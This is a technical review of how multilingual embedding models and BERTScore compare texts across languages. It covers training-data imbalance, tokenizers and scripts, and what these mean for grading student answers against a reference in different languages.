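Contrastive training could correct what pretraining leaves behind, but its data are uneven as well. For one text and its matching text, a common form of the loss is

loss = −ln [ e^(s₊/t) / (e^(s₊/t) + Σ e^(s₋/t)) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity of the matching pair, each s₋ is the similarity to a mismatched text in the batch, and t is a constant called the temperature. Suppose t is 0.1 and the batch contains two mismatched texts, both with similarity 0.60. If the match has similarity 0.65, the loss is 0.79. If training raises the match to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.09. Training steps like this widen the gap in similarity between related and unrelated texts. A language with few pairs gets few of these steps and depends on what the model carries over from other languages, so its slope may stay flatter.

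The loss also allows each language to have its own similarity floor, because all the similarities in the formula involve the same starting text. For a Hindi question, training compares the right Hindi answer with wrong answers, but it never directly compares the similarity of a Hindi pair with that of a German pair.

The mix of languages in a training batch also matters. If the match is in Hindi and the mismatched texts are in English, the model can reduce the loss just by recognising Hindi. This would enlarge the part of the vectors that encodes language and raise the similarity scores of unrelated Hindi texts. If all the texts are in Hindi, recognising the language doesn't help, and the model has to use the content.

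A model may receive some kinds of training only in English. *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026) describes an embedding model for online shopping, trained on 3.57 million examples. Six languages with low or medium resource levels supply about a quarter of its general data. But its clustering examples are all in English, as are those for natural language inference, where a model learns whether one sentence follows from another. The developers tried multilingual inference data but dropped it because it lowered overall performance. Inference data often teaches a model to separate sentences that share most of their words but contradict each other, and a grader needs this ability when a wrong answer resembles the reference. If the ability doesn't carry over fully from English, such wrong answers in other languages will score too high.

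### Parallel data anchored to English

Most collections of parallel texts pair English with another language. For instance, Conan-Embedding-v2's developers translated queries from MS MARCO, an English search collection, into 26 languages. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes the same pattern in EuroLLM, a language model for European languages whose parallel data were mainly aligned with English for the first 90% of training. Only the last 10% used sources that pair other languages directly.

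Training data anchored to English pull German and Hindi towards English, but towards each other only indirectly. Suppose a German sentence and a Hindi sentence each have a cosine of 0.95 with the same English translation, an angle of about 18 degrees. If they lie on opposite sides of the English vector, the angle between them is about 36 degrees and their cosine is only 0.805. Such training data could therefore let pairs that include English reach higher scores than other pairs.

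The LaBSE ceilings that Sun and colleagues publish for StrategyQA do not show the predicted advantage for English. The six language pairs that include English average 0.940, and the other fifteen average 0.946. With Mistral's translations, the averages are 0.942 and 0.945. These differences are too small to show a disadvantage for English. The ceilings come from the top of each distribution, so English could still have an advantage among average translations.

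### Experiments that change only the data

A correlation between the amount of training data and scores across languages cannot isolate the effect of the data, because languages with less text online also differ in script, grammar and relation to English. A few experiments avoid this problem by training models that differ only in their data.

The cleanest evidence comes from Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*. They made a second "language" by duplicating every English token, so that the copy had the same grammar and meanings but shared no tokens with the original. They then trained small language models on different mixtures of the two. The vectors of matching tokens had an average cosine of 0.02 when the shares were equal, and 0.28 when the mixture was 90% original and 10% copy. The imbalance brought the two languages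 closer together, apparently because what the model learned from one now also helped with the other.

The effect did not carry over to the real languages tested, English and French. When one language dominated the training data, the model's internal states for translated sentences were no more similar. The experiments with cloned languages show that imbalance can raise the upper limit on similarity between languages. The English-French result is a better guide to actual models, although it covers only one closely related pair and models far smaller than current ones.

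Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied the English share of the training data from 90% to 20% and divided the rest equally between German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of all five languages, so that only the training mix changed. In the 12-layer models, features that respond to several languages dominated the middle layers under every mix, and in a model trained without English, so a shared space does not require a dominant language. But the researchers measured which features were active, and a model could use the same features for German and Arabic while giving them different similarity floors.

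Bafna and colleagues trained small encoders on 10 to 100 languages, starting with those that had the most text. In some runs the total amount of text was fixed, so each added language left less for the others. In other runs the total grew. They measured how many of a text's 20 nearest neighbours matched those in a strong English model, and how often a text's closest match in another language was its translation. Both measures got worse in four of eight configurations. In most of the other four, the tested languages kept the same amount of text. Adding 90 more languages made little difference to the ten languages with the most text, as long as their own text did not shrink.

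This is good evidence that the amount of text per language affects quality. But both measures depend on the order of similarities, so they would miss an offset between languages. The researchers also tracked the mean cosine over all texts to check whether the vectors were collapsing into one point. They found no sign of collapse, but an average over all languages can hide differences in their similarity floors.

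*AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025) adapted an embedding model to African languages by contrastive training on natural language inference examples. In one version, both sentences in each example were in the same African language. The second version added copies with both sentences in English and with one sentence in each language, in both orders. With everything else fixed, the second version raised the average benchmark score from 62.3 to 63.2 and improved the matching of translations. The gain is modest, but it supports the idea that training on cross-language pairs makes a model rely less on the language of a text.

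Adding a language to the training data can change similarities even within English, so English is not a fixed standard for measuring how other languages deviate. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English alone with models trained on English and one other language. It aligned each pair of models on 3,000 common words, then compared the positions of 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as red against white. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from the English-only models more than English-only models with different random starts differed from each other.

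None of these experiments varied the mix of languages in an embedding model's training data and measured the similarity floor and ceiling for each language. The idea that unequal data produces an unequal scale is therefore plausible but only partly supported.

### Correlations with resource level

*ALEE* (2026), the test with altered English sentences described earlier, gives the broadest correlational evidence that embeddings tend to be more accurate in languages with more web text. It compares accuracy in each language, averaged over several models, with the amount of text in that language in CC-100, a widely used collection of web text. The rank correlation was 0.766 on one test set and 0.733 on another.

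This correlation is with ALEE's accuracy, not with the level of scores. ALEE's accuracy counts only how often the translation lies closer to the original sentence than to the altered one, so it cannot detect whether scores in one language are consistently higher or lower than in another. The result supports a warning about validity in languages with little text, but a teacher cannot use it to work out how many points to add to a Hindi score.

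### Documents in more than one language

Students sometimes mix languages in one answer, so a single vector has to represent them all. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) tested how evenly two embedding models, Alibaba's mGTE and Jina AI's jina-v3, represent the parts of such a text. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, German, Italian, Korean or Hindi into one document. They then measured the cosine similarity between the document's vector and the vector of each article alone, and repeated this with the articles in every possible order. A fair vector would be equally similar to all the articles on average.

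The first article dominated the document's vector in both models and every language, though less so in English and Chinese documents. In mixed documents, where the first article was in one language and all later ones were in another, later English articles remained well represented, as did later Chinese articles with mGTE. Later German articles lost much more of their influence.

This looks like an effect of training data, but that explanation fits only partly, because the researchers also class German and Italian as high-resource languages and neither has the advantage that English has. Article length may contribute, since the English articles in the collection were longer on average and jina-v3 averages over all tokens. Length cannot explain the result for Chinese, whose articles were 31% shorter than the English ones.

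Part of the position effect arises because mGTE represents a document by the vector of a special token at its start, which draws most heavily on roughly the first 128 tokens of text. The language preference has not yet been explained. The result suggests that an English passage in a long German essay could affect the score more than its length warrants. However, the study used articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, which are much longer than most exam answers, and did not test short texts.

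### Whether imbalance predicts the direction of the skew

The imbalance in training data does not reliably predict which languages get higher similarity scores. On StrategyQA, the LaBSE ceiling averaged over each language's six pairs is 0.958 for Spanish, 0.943 for Hindi, 0.940 for English and 0.932 for Chinese. Hindi's average is slightly higher than those of English and Chinese, although it has far less text online than either.

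Sun and colleagues also compared whole solutions using BGE-M3, a multilingual model that accepts longer texts, and found the opposite pattern. For Claude Opus 4.6, pairs that included English had an average cosine similarity of 0.821 on MMLU-ProX, against 0.790 for the other pairs. The gap was similar on the other two benchmarks (0.843 against 0.808, and 0.807 against 0.769). These solutions are not translations of each other, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in agreement. But the pattern resembles Lai's finding that a language can look more repetitive than English with LaBSE and less repetitive with BGE-M3.

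A language's effect on similarity scores can also depend on whether it is the language of the question or the document. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) used LaBSE to compare questions with the documents that language models cited in their answers. Non-English questions were more similar to cited documents in their own language than to those in other languages. For English questions, the document's language made no significant difference. A uniform increase in scores for English text would not produce this pattern.

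Training a model on more of the languages in a group doesn't guarantee a wider similarity scale. In the study by Idris and colleagues, the model with the largest gap between translations and other sentences (0.035) had seen only 6 of the 12 languages during training, while the model that had seen all 12 had the smallest gap (0.004). The three models also differ in size and training, so broader coverage may not have caused the smaller gap. Still, the comparison shows that a developer's list of supported languages is a poor guide to the scale.

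A language's resource level helps show where to look for problems. Validity is likely to be lower, and the slope perhaps flatter, in languages with little training text. The sign and size of the offset have to be measured with the same embedding model and languages used for grading, on texts about the same subject as the answers.

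## What writing systems and tokenizers add

Developers fill a tokenizer's vocabulary with the pieces of text that are most common in a sample, so some scripts get many long pieces and others get few or very short ones. This could distort similarity scores even between languages that a model otherwise handles equally well.

### From a sentence to its pieces

The question "how are you" is आप कैसे हैं in Hindi, which many Indians type in Latin letters as "aap kaise hain". Computers store text as bytes, and UTF-8, the usual standard, uses one byte for a plain Latin letter and three for a Devanagari character. Counting spaces, the English takes 11 bytes, the romanized Hindi 14 and the Devanagari 29.

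Many tokenizers start from these bytes. Training repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in the sample and adds the result to the vocabulary as a new piece, until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, "how", "are" and "you" soon become single pieces, and the English question takes three tokens. Few Devanagari pairs are frequent enough to be merged, so the Hindi question may take nearly 29 tokens. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) describes this effect in tokenizers trained only on English.

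Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, counted the tokens in a 33-word Spanish sentence and an eight-word Hebrew one. Hebrew writers normally leave out vowel marks. The table gives tokens per word for three tokenizers.

| Sentence | LLaMA | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Hebrew without vowel marks | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Hebrew with vowel marks | 12.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

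Some of this gap comes from the language itself, because Hebrew attaches "the" and "in" to the next word. Parallel sentences give a fairer comparison. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses 997 parallel sentences per language and divides each language's token count by the English count. Even languages with few speakers get low ratios if they are written in Latin script, while those in other scripts get high ones. Shan, a language of Myanmar, needs 19 times as many tokens as English with the GPT-2 tokenizer.

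Multilingual BERT needs less than half as many tokens for Shan as for English, but this is probably a sign of failure. *Inherited Weights* (2026) explains that a tokenizer that lacks a script's characters may replace long stretches of text with a single unknown token. Multilingual BERT did this to three words of an Arabic sentence in Gorman and Pinter's test. Even unrelated answers get the same vector, and therefore a cosine of 1, if they turn into the same unknown tokens. A later section covers a similar collapse in English-only models.

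### Whether more pieces make a worse vector

Unlike a piece such as "how", a single byte of a Devanagari character has no meaning for the network to learn, so the network has to rebuild the word from its pieces before it can represent the sentence. *ALEE* found that languages cut into more pieces tend to have lower accuracy, with rank correlations of −0.52, −0.79 and −0.71 on its three test sets. The pattern also appears among six written varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language in Latin script, so script alone doesn't explain it.

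These correlations do not show that the number of tokens causes the errors, because languages with little training text also get few vocabulary entries. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly in *Same Entity, Different Script* by asking language models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin script and 8.5% in Devanagari, where it needed about three times as many tokens per name.

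The researchers then romanized the Devanagari names automatically, which cut their average length from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4 but did not reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy recovered only with the Latin spellings people actually use, which the automatic methods reproduced for less than 5% of names. A familiar written form therefore seems to matter more than a low token count, at least for names and this kind of model.

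The token count depends more on the tokenizer than on the script. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares Indian-language texts with their own romanized versions. With an older OpenAI tokenizer, the romanized text takes 0.25 to 0.53 times as many tokens as the original. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the token counts are close for most languages. With Sarvam-1, which was built for Indian languages, the romanized text takes 1.55 to 1.86 times as many.

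Many embedding models use the same tokenizer. Of the 14 encoder models in *ALEE*, five are built on XLM-R and three others reuse its tokenizer. Repeating a test with a second embedding model is therefore a weak check for tokenizer effects unless that model splits text differently.

### One language in two scripts

Serbian allows an unusually clean test of the effect of script, because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a simple rule converts one into the other. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, wrote 30 sentences in both. Google's Gemma models split the two versions into similar numbers of tokens, but the versions had no tokens in common. LaBSE gave the two versions of a sentence a cosine similarity above 0.95, higher than it typically gave paraphrases within one script, so a change of script alone need not lower the similarity much.

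Results are much worse for romanizations that are rare in training data. In *Lost in Transliteration*, Chari, Ounis and MacAvaney (2025) romanized Russian and Chinese search queries with the program Uroman and left the documents in their original script. They scored each query as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or zero if none was in the top ten. With BGE-M3, the average score fell from 0.244 to 0.124 for Russian and from 0.234 to 0.008 for Chinese. A student who types a Hindi answer in Latin letters could have the same problem if the reference answer is in Devanagari.

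Part of the Chinese loss is unavoidable. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *TransliCo* that Uroman leaves out Chinese tones, so different words end up with the same spelling. Romanized Russian keeps most of its distinctions, and additional training nearly closed the gap between scripts. After Chari and colleagues trained BGE-M3 on an even mix of original and romanized queries, Russian scored 0.277 in Cyrillic and 0.263 in Latin letters. Chinese still had a wide gap, with 0.264 in the original script and 0.138 in Latin letters. On a collection of news articles, the same training improved results for romanized Russian queries but made them less accurate for Cyrillic ones.

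Studies of language models' internals seem to disagree about how much script matters. Karne compared the features, or recurring patterns of activity, that sentences activate in Gemma. Overlap was measured as the number of shared features divided by the number active in either sentence. It was 0.58 for the same sentence in the two scripts, about 0.54 for paraphrases in one script, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found overlaps typically below 0.3 between original and romanized text in several languages, and almost none between romanized text and English.

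The two results are compatible. Verma and colleagues counted only units that respond mainly to one language, which are the most likely to depend on that language's usual script, while Karne counted all active features. Serbs also write in both scripts every day, whereas a program produced the romanizations in Verma and colleagues' study. Even for Serbian, *Synthetic Dataset Creation and Fine-Tuning of Transformer Models for Question Answering* (2024) reports better results in Latin script than in Cyrillic, and attributes the difference mainly to the smaller amount of Cyrillic text in pretraining.

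### Names in Wikidata

An older study found that the size of a script effect depends on the method. In *Statistical and Neural Methods for Cross-lingual Entity Label Mapping in Knowledge Graphs*, Amaral, Pinnis and colleagues (2022) compared the names of people, organisations and places in ten language versions of the open database Wikidata. With each method, average similarity was about the same for the eight languages in Latin script and lower for Russian and Chinese. The drop was largest with a method based on dictionaries and spelling, smaller with embeddings of word pieces, and smallest with sentence embeddings from LASER and LaBSE.

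The researchers suggest that the gap may arise because names in different scripts really are less alike, or because the methods fail to recognise their similarity. The first reason surely accounts for some of the gap, since about half of the entities had a name spelled identically in two languages, such as "Bahrain" in Swedish and English.

Lower similarity did not always mean worse matching. When the task was to pick out the equivalent names, LaBSE's accuracy was 0.897 for Russian, slightly above its overall figure of 0.882, but only 0.768 for Chinese. Russian similarity scores thus seem to be offset without being less valid. The comparison somewhat overstates LaBSE's performance on Russian, because the Russian names were easier to match. Random matching reached an accuracy of 0.758 on them, against 0.656 overall.

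Gopal and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern in Malayalam. Qwen recognised only 5.3% of matching names in Malayalam script, against 48.8% in Latin. Yet a randomly chosen matching pair scored higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair 92.5% of the time in Malayalam script and 99.0% in Latin. The scores still mostly separated matches from non-matches, but most matching pairs in Malayalam script fell below the cut-off. In Marathi, adding the same constant to every score raised the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching pairs from 0.525 to 0.879.

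### Shared letters and borrowed words

Suppose the English reference answer is "Napoleon lost at Waterloo". The German answer "Napoleon siegte bei Waterloo" means that he won, but it spells both names exactly as the reference does. A correct answer in Hindi shares no letters with the reference. A token-matching grader can pair the identical names, so it may score the wrong German answer higher than the correct Hindi one.

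Sharing tokens across languages can give even unrelated words similar vectors. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained small language models on English and one other language, and controlled which tokens the two languages shared. In one version, they shared only the tokens whose meanings differed most between the languages. For Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, these tokens had more similar vectors across languages than tokens with similar meanings did. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) reports a related effect for Dutch and English words with the same spelling, which became less similar when each language had its own vocabulary entry for the word.

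But shared tokens also help models learn. Kallini and colleagues trained their models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them in the second language. Accuracy in Spanish was 42.7% without shared tokens and 74.6% when the languages shared only tokens that mean different things in each. Removing the overlap would therefore be a poor way to make scores comparable. High similarity between German and English partly reflects better transfer and partly spelling, and the score doesn't show how much comes from each.

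Spelling can dominate the score when the reference is in English and the answers contain English words. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to put 142 English answers into romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, and compared the results with the English originals. For one model, the share of English words in the output correlated at 0.955 with BERTScore and 0.805 with the BGE-M3 cosine. Some of its "Telugu" answers were exact copies of the English and scored 1.000, while its genuine romanized Telugu averaged about 0.67 with BGE-M3. A copy preserves the meaning but is useless to someone who asked for Telugu. Empty answers scored about 0.42 on BERTScore.

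### Letter case, accents and invisible characters

Two texts that look identical can give a tokenizer different input. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows "é" to be encoded as one character or as "e" followed by a separate accent. *TokSuite* (2025) points out that a vocabulary can contain both versions as different tokens. Gorman and Pinter found two encodings of the Hindi word for "flood" in one professionally made collection. Converting the collection to a single form raised a grammar parser's accuracy from 87.09% to 87.38%, a small gain that took almost no effort.

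The usual remedy is to convert all texts to NFC, a form that joins letters and accents where it can. Another form, NFKC, also replaces special versions of a character with the ordinary one. It turns 10² into 102, so a grader of mathematics answers should avoid it. *Data interference* (2025) gives a similar warning about subscripts.

*Institutional Books* (2026) removes zero-width spaces, which mark possible line breaks in languages such as Thai and Japanese, because text-recognition software inserts them inconsistently. But Marathi and Malayalam use other zero-width characters to control how letters combine, so deleting every invisible character would damage correct text in these languages.

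Removing accents can also destroy meaning. In Greek, νόμος means "law" and νομός means "county". Gorman and Pinter therefore advise against it in most cases. Removing vowel marks from both texts seems reasonable, though, when an Arabic textbook's reference answer has them and the students' answers don't. In an example from Gorman and Pinter, an Arabic sentence takes 77 XLM-R tokens with the marks and 26 without, so the difference could lower the score of a correct answer.

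Capitalisation can affect scores only in scripts that have letter case, which the Hindi and Japanese scripts do not. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) changed the capitalisation of claims and searched for matching fact-checks. Embedding models with case-sensitive tokenizers did markedly worse after the change, while the others were barely affected. With such a case-sensitive model, a German answer typed in capitals could lose points.

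### Word boundaries, compounds and ambiguous characters

Chinese, Japanese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so a grader that works word by word first needs a program to find the boundaries. The effect of this step is hard to predict. When Chari and colleagues split Chinese queries into words before romanizing them, results improved further with BGE-M3 but not with a second model.

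German and Dutch have the opposite problem, since they write compounds as single words. "Health insurance" is "Krankenversicherung" in German, and a tokenizer may split it somewhere other than between its parts. Rare words of this kind can get misleading vectors. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.47 between "emphasize" and its direct Dutch translation "beklemtonen", which comes from a compound meaning "stress". Other Dutch verbs were closer to the English word. This is a single example, and the paper does not test whether the tokenizer was responsible.

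A single Chinese character can have several unrelated meanings. For example, 行 can mean "to walk", "all right" or "a row". The other words in a sentence usually make the meaning clear, but a one-word answer gives the model no such context. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) adds that isolated words may be unlike anything in an embedding model's training data, and that extra spaces around them even change some models' embeddings. An offset measured on full sentences may therefore be wrong for one-word answers, which need a separate test.

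## Scoring answers by their similarity to a reference

A teacher can write a reference answer and use an embedding model to score each student's answer by its similarity to that reference. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) lists short-answer grading among the uses of semantic textual similarity, the task of measuring how close two sentences are in meaning. The scoring method can compare the two answers token by token or as whole texts.

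### Token matching with BERTScore

BERTScore takes token vectors from a model such as BERT and computes the cosine between every answer token and every reference token. The table shows invented cosines for the reference "heat melts ice" and the answer "warmth melts the ice".

| Answer token | heat | melts | ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| warmth | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| melts | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
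| ice | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Recall measures how well the answer covers the reference. It is the average of the highest value in each column: (0.85 + 0.95 + 0.90)/3 = 0.90. Precision measures how much of the answer has a counterpart in the reference. It is the average of the highest value in each row: (0.85 + 0.95 + 0.50 + 0.90)/4 = 0.80. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.90 / 1.70 = 0.85

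An answer scores lower on recall if it omits part of the reference, and lower on precision if it adds anything, even something correct. A teacher who doesn't want to penalize extra detail could use recall alone.

All tokens count equally by default, so a word that the tokenizer splits into four pieces has four times the weight of an unsplit word. Zhang and colleagues offer an option to give tokens more weight the fewer reference texts they appear in. These weights are unreliable with only a few references, so the option is of little use to a teacher with one reference per question.

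The simpler alternative, a single cosine between whole-text vectors, cannot show whether an answer left something out or added something.

### Different default models for different languages

The standard BERTScore software asks for a language code and chooses the model itself. In their documentation for version 0.3.5, Zhang and colleagues list these defaults:

| Language | Default model |
|---|---|
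| English | RoBERTa-large |
| English scientific text | SciBERT |
| Chinese | Chinese BERT |
| All others | Multilingual BERT |

A user who scores English, Chinese and German answers with these settings gets numbers from three different networks. Tacheny's comparison of English models showed how much the meaning of a cosine can vary between networks, so a gap between raw English and German scores may come from the networks rather than the answers. German and Hindi scores come from the same network, but their scales may still differ. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional rescaling for each language and model, which a later section examines.

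*Overview of BioASQ 2025* (2025) reports on a biomedical text-processing competition whose organisers ranked summaries of clinical texts mainly by BERTScore. They note that using multilingual BERT instead of a language-specific model hurt the non-English results. Rankings within one language are still fair because the same model scored all competitors, but a lower score in another language doesn't show that its summaries were worse.

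Users can avoid this by choosing one multilingual model and one layer for all languages. A layer is one of the network's successive processing steps, and BERTScore takes its token vectors from a single layer. The default layers come from tests on translations into English, so they may not be the best choice for Hindi. The software also prints a code that records the model, layer and version. If a paper reports this code, readers can check whether two scores came from the same model.

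The default models also read at most 510 tokens, and the software cuts off the rest of a longer answer. At the rates given earlier for multilingual BERT (1.8 tokens per Spanish word and 2.5 per Hebrew word), the limit is about 280 words in Spanish and 200 in Hebrew.

### Early results for summaries in eight languages

Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) ran the first systematic check of such metrics across languages, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages*. They took 135 documents in each of eight languages and summarised every one with two models that are now long outdated. Three crowd workers compared each summary with a human-written reference. They rated, on a slider from 1 to 100, how much of the summary's information was also in the reference (focus) and how much of the reference's information was in the summary (coverage). Each batch of 100 items included ten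 controls to catch careless workers.

The table shows the results for focus. Rater agreement is the correlation between one worker's ratings and the average of the other workers' ratings. The last two columns show how well the human ratings correlate with BERTScore, using multilingual BERT, and with ROUGE-1, an older metric that counts shared words.

| Language | Rater agreement | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 |
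|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Russian | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Spanish | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| French | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Indonesian | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Turkish | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| German | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

For coverage, BERTScore's correlations ranged from 0.64 in English to 0.90 in German. Noise in the ratings limits the correlation that any metric can reach, so this gap is not good evidence that multilingual BERT understands German much better than English. If half of the variance in the ratings is noise, even a perfect grader cannot exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. Across the eight languages, BERTScore's correlation for focus tended to be higher where raters agreed more, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two. Simple word counting also reaches 0.88 in German, so the German summaries were probably easy to judge.

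Koto and colleagues also tested BERT models trained for each language. These were hardly better on average than multilingual BERT (0.72 for both on focus, and 0.77 against 0.76 on coverage). Using one model for all languages would therefore have reduced validity only slightly on these summaries.

The study measured validity only within each language. The documents differed between languages, and the researchers standardised each worker's ratings to the same average and spread. This corrects for strict and lenient workers, but it also removes any difference in average quality between languages from the ratings, so the data cannot be used to detect an offset.

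### Weaker agreement in newer tests

Correlations are much lower in newer studies. In *Beyond N-Grams*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) studied summaries that GPT-3.5 and Gemini wrote in Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Japanese, Spanish, Turkish, Ukrainian and Yoruba. To get a wider range of quality, they damaged a third of the summaries, for example by swapping names or inserting an unrelated sentence. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 4 for coherence and completeness. BERTScore with multilingual BERT correlated with coherence at 0.23 in high-resource languages and 0.16 in low-resource ones, and with completeness at 0.16 and 0.15.

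One likely reason for the drop is that raters in the newer study judged each summary against the source article, while those in 2021 judged its overlap with the reference, which is what BERTScore is designed to measure. The newer figures are more relevant to a teacher because a good answer can differ from the reference.

The language-specific models raised the correlation with coherence from 0.15 to 0.32 for Japanese and Turkish, but lowered the correlation with completeness from 0.16 to −0.03 for Spanish and Ukrainian. The Japanese data are limited because the researchers found only one Japanese rater on the crowdsourcing platform.

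The study's results for Arabic and Hebrew also show how easily validity and comparability can be confused. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of −0.25 with coherence ratings across the two languages, against 0.15 for BERTScore with multilingual BERT. The researchers attribute the negative value to the languages' complex word forms. But raters gave Hebrew summaries an average of 3.8 for coherence and Arabic ones only 2.6. If the calculation pooled the two languages, and ROUGE-1 scores were lower in Hebrew, the correlation could be negative even if the metric ranked summaries correctly within each language. Measuring validity requires a separate correlation for each language.

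*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 metrics on Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. Two native speakers per language rated machine-written summaries and translations from 1 to 5. The table gives the metrics' correlations with these ratings over all six languages. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, to rate the texts directly.

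| Metric | Summary: faithfulness | Summary: coverage | Translation: adequacy | Translation: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.208 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.310 |
| LaBSE cosine | 0.132 | 0.172 | 0.286 | 0.346 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.251 | 0.277 | 0.311 | 0.379 |

These values are low even though the researchers tried 144 versions of BERTScore and kept the one that agreed best with the raters. Noise in the ratings only partly explains them, because the two raters' scores for a single criterion had correlations from 0.40 to 0.86. LaBSE was better than BERTScore on translations, which are single sentences, and worse on summaries.

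Most metrics, including BERTScore and LaBSE, ranked the systems in the same order as the raters did. But there were only three systems per task, so a random order would match one time in six. Scores that are too noisy for grading individual answers can still give a usable average over many answers.

The best metrics agreed with raters most closely in Telugu. Agreement was lowest in Marathi for summaries and in Hindi for translations, although Hindi has by far the most text online of the six languages. How closely the raters agreed with each other may explain this as well. On translations, the two Telugu raters' average scores correlated at 0.87 and the two Hindi raters' at 0.61.

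In the only part of the study that bears on comparability, the researchers damaged reference texts in controlled ways and measured how far the scores fell. Negating the verb lowered BERTScore much more in Tamil and Telugu than in the other four languages. A student who states the opposite of a fact could therefore lose more points in Tamil than in Hindi, which is a difference in slope. But the program inserted different negation markers in each language, which may have changed the text more in some than in others.

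### Sentence pairs in high- and low-resource languages

Tests on sentence pairs suit whole-text similarity better because the raters judge similarity itself, usually on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning). *MUSTS* (Ranasinghe, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2025) brings together such datasets for 13 languages. It excludes uncorrected machine translations and datasets about relatedness, a looser notion under which "doctor" and "hospital" are close. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings in seven of the languages. SFR-Embedding-2_R is a large embedding model built from a language model, and infoXLM is a smaller multilingual network that the researchers trained on human ratings from all 13 languages.

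| Language | LaBSE | SFR-Embedding-2_R | infoXLM, trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.891 | 0.896 | 0.905 |
| English | 0.722 | 0.863 | 0.893 |
| Japanese | 0.761 | 0.778 | 0.844 |
| Arabic | 0.690 | 0.788 | 0.851 |
| Serbian | 0.756 | 0.836 | 0.869 |
| Tamil | 0.551 | 0.334 | 0.848 |
| Sinhala | 0.499 | 0.399 | 0.825 |

The larger model performs better than LaBSE in the first five languages but clearly worse in Tamil and Sinhala, so a high score on English benchmarks does not reliably predict performance in these two. Noisy ratings cannot be the main cause of the low values, because the trained network reaches more than 0.8 on the same sentences. Some of that result may come from learning patterns specific to each dataset, which would not appear in a new set of answers.

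The exact figures for Tamil and Sinhala are uncertain because each test has only 100 pairs. For LaBSE in Sinhala, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.6. The sentences also differ between languages. LaBSE probably does better in French than in English because the French pairs are easier, since they come from encyclopedias and the English pairs come from another source. Like the summary studies, *MUSTS* measures validity within each language, so it would not detect an offset between languages.

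*Modular Sentence Encoders* (2024) reports an average correlation of 0.69 between LaBSE's scores and ratings for a collection of low-resource African and Asian languages, but the ratings measure relatedness. *VoxSumm* (2026) compares BERTScore with human ratings of spoken-news summaries in ten languages, including Amharic and Swahili.

### References in another language

A school with students from several countries may want to grade all answers against one English reference. To do this with BERTScore, the school must choose a model by hand, because the language code for English loads a model trained on English text, which scores Spanish answers unreliably.

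Even a multilingual model's similarity scores can be less valid when the two texts are in different languages. *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation* (2020) reports that LaBSE's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.794 for English pairs and 0.808 for Spanish pairs, but only 0.655 when one sentence was English and the other Spanish. The paper's own model, trained to imitate an English model's vectors in 50 languages, dropped much less, from 0.888 for English pairs and 0.863 for Spanish pairs to 0.831 for mixed pairs.

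A more serious problem arises when answers in several languages compete, because many models favour texts in the language of the query. *LAReQA* (2020), which tests searching for answers in many languages at once, calls this same-language bias. In the extreme case, a model ranks wrong answers in the language of the question above every correct answer in another language. The bias varies in strength, and Nomic was the most balanced model in *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?*.

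If all the answers are in Spanish and the reference is in English, the bias lowers every score but may not change their ranking. If some answers are in English, the bias puts the Spanish ones at a disadvantage. In either case, a cut-off chosen on English answers would be unfair to Spanish ones.

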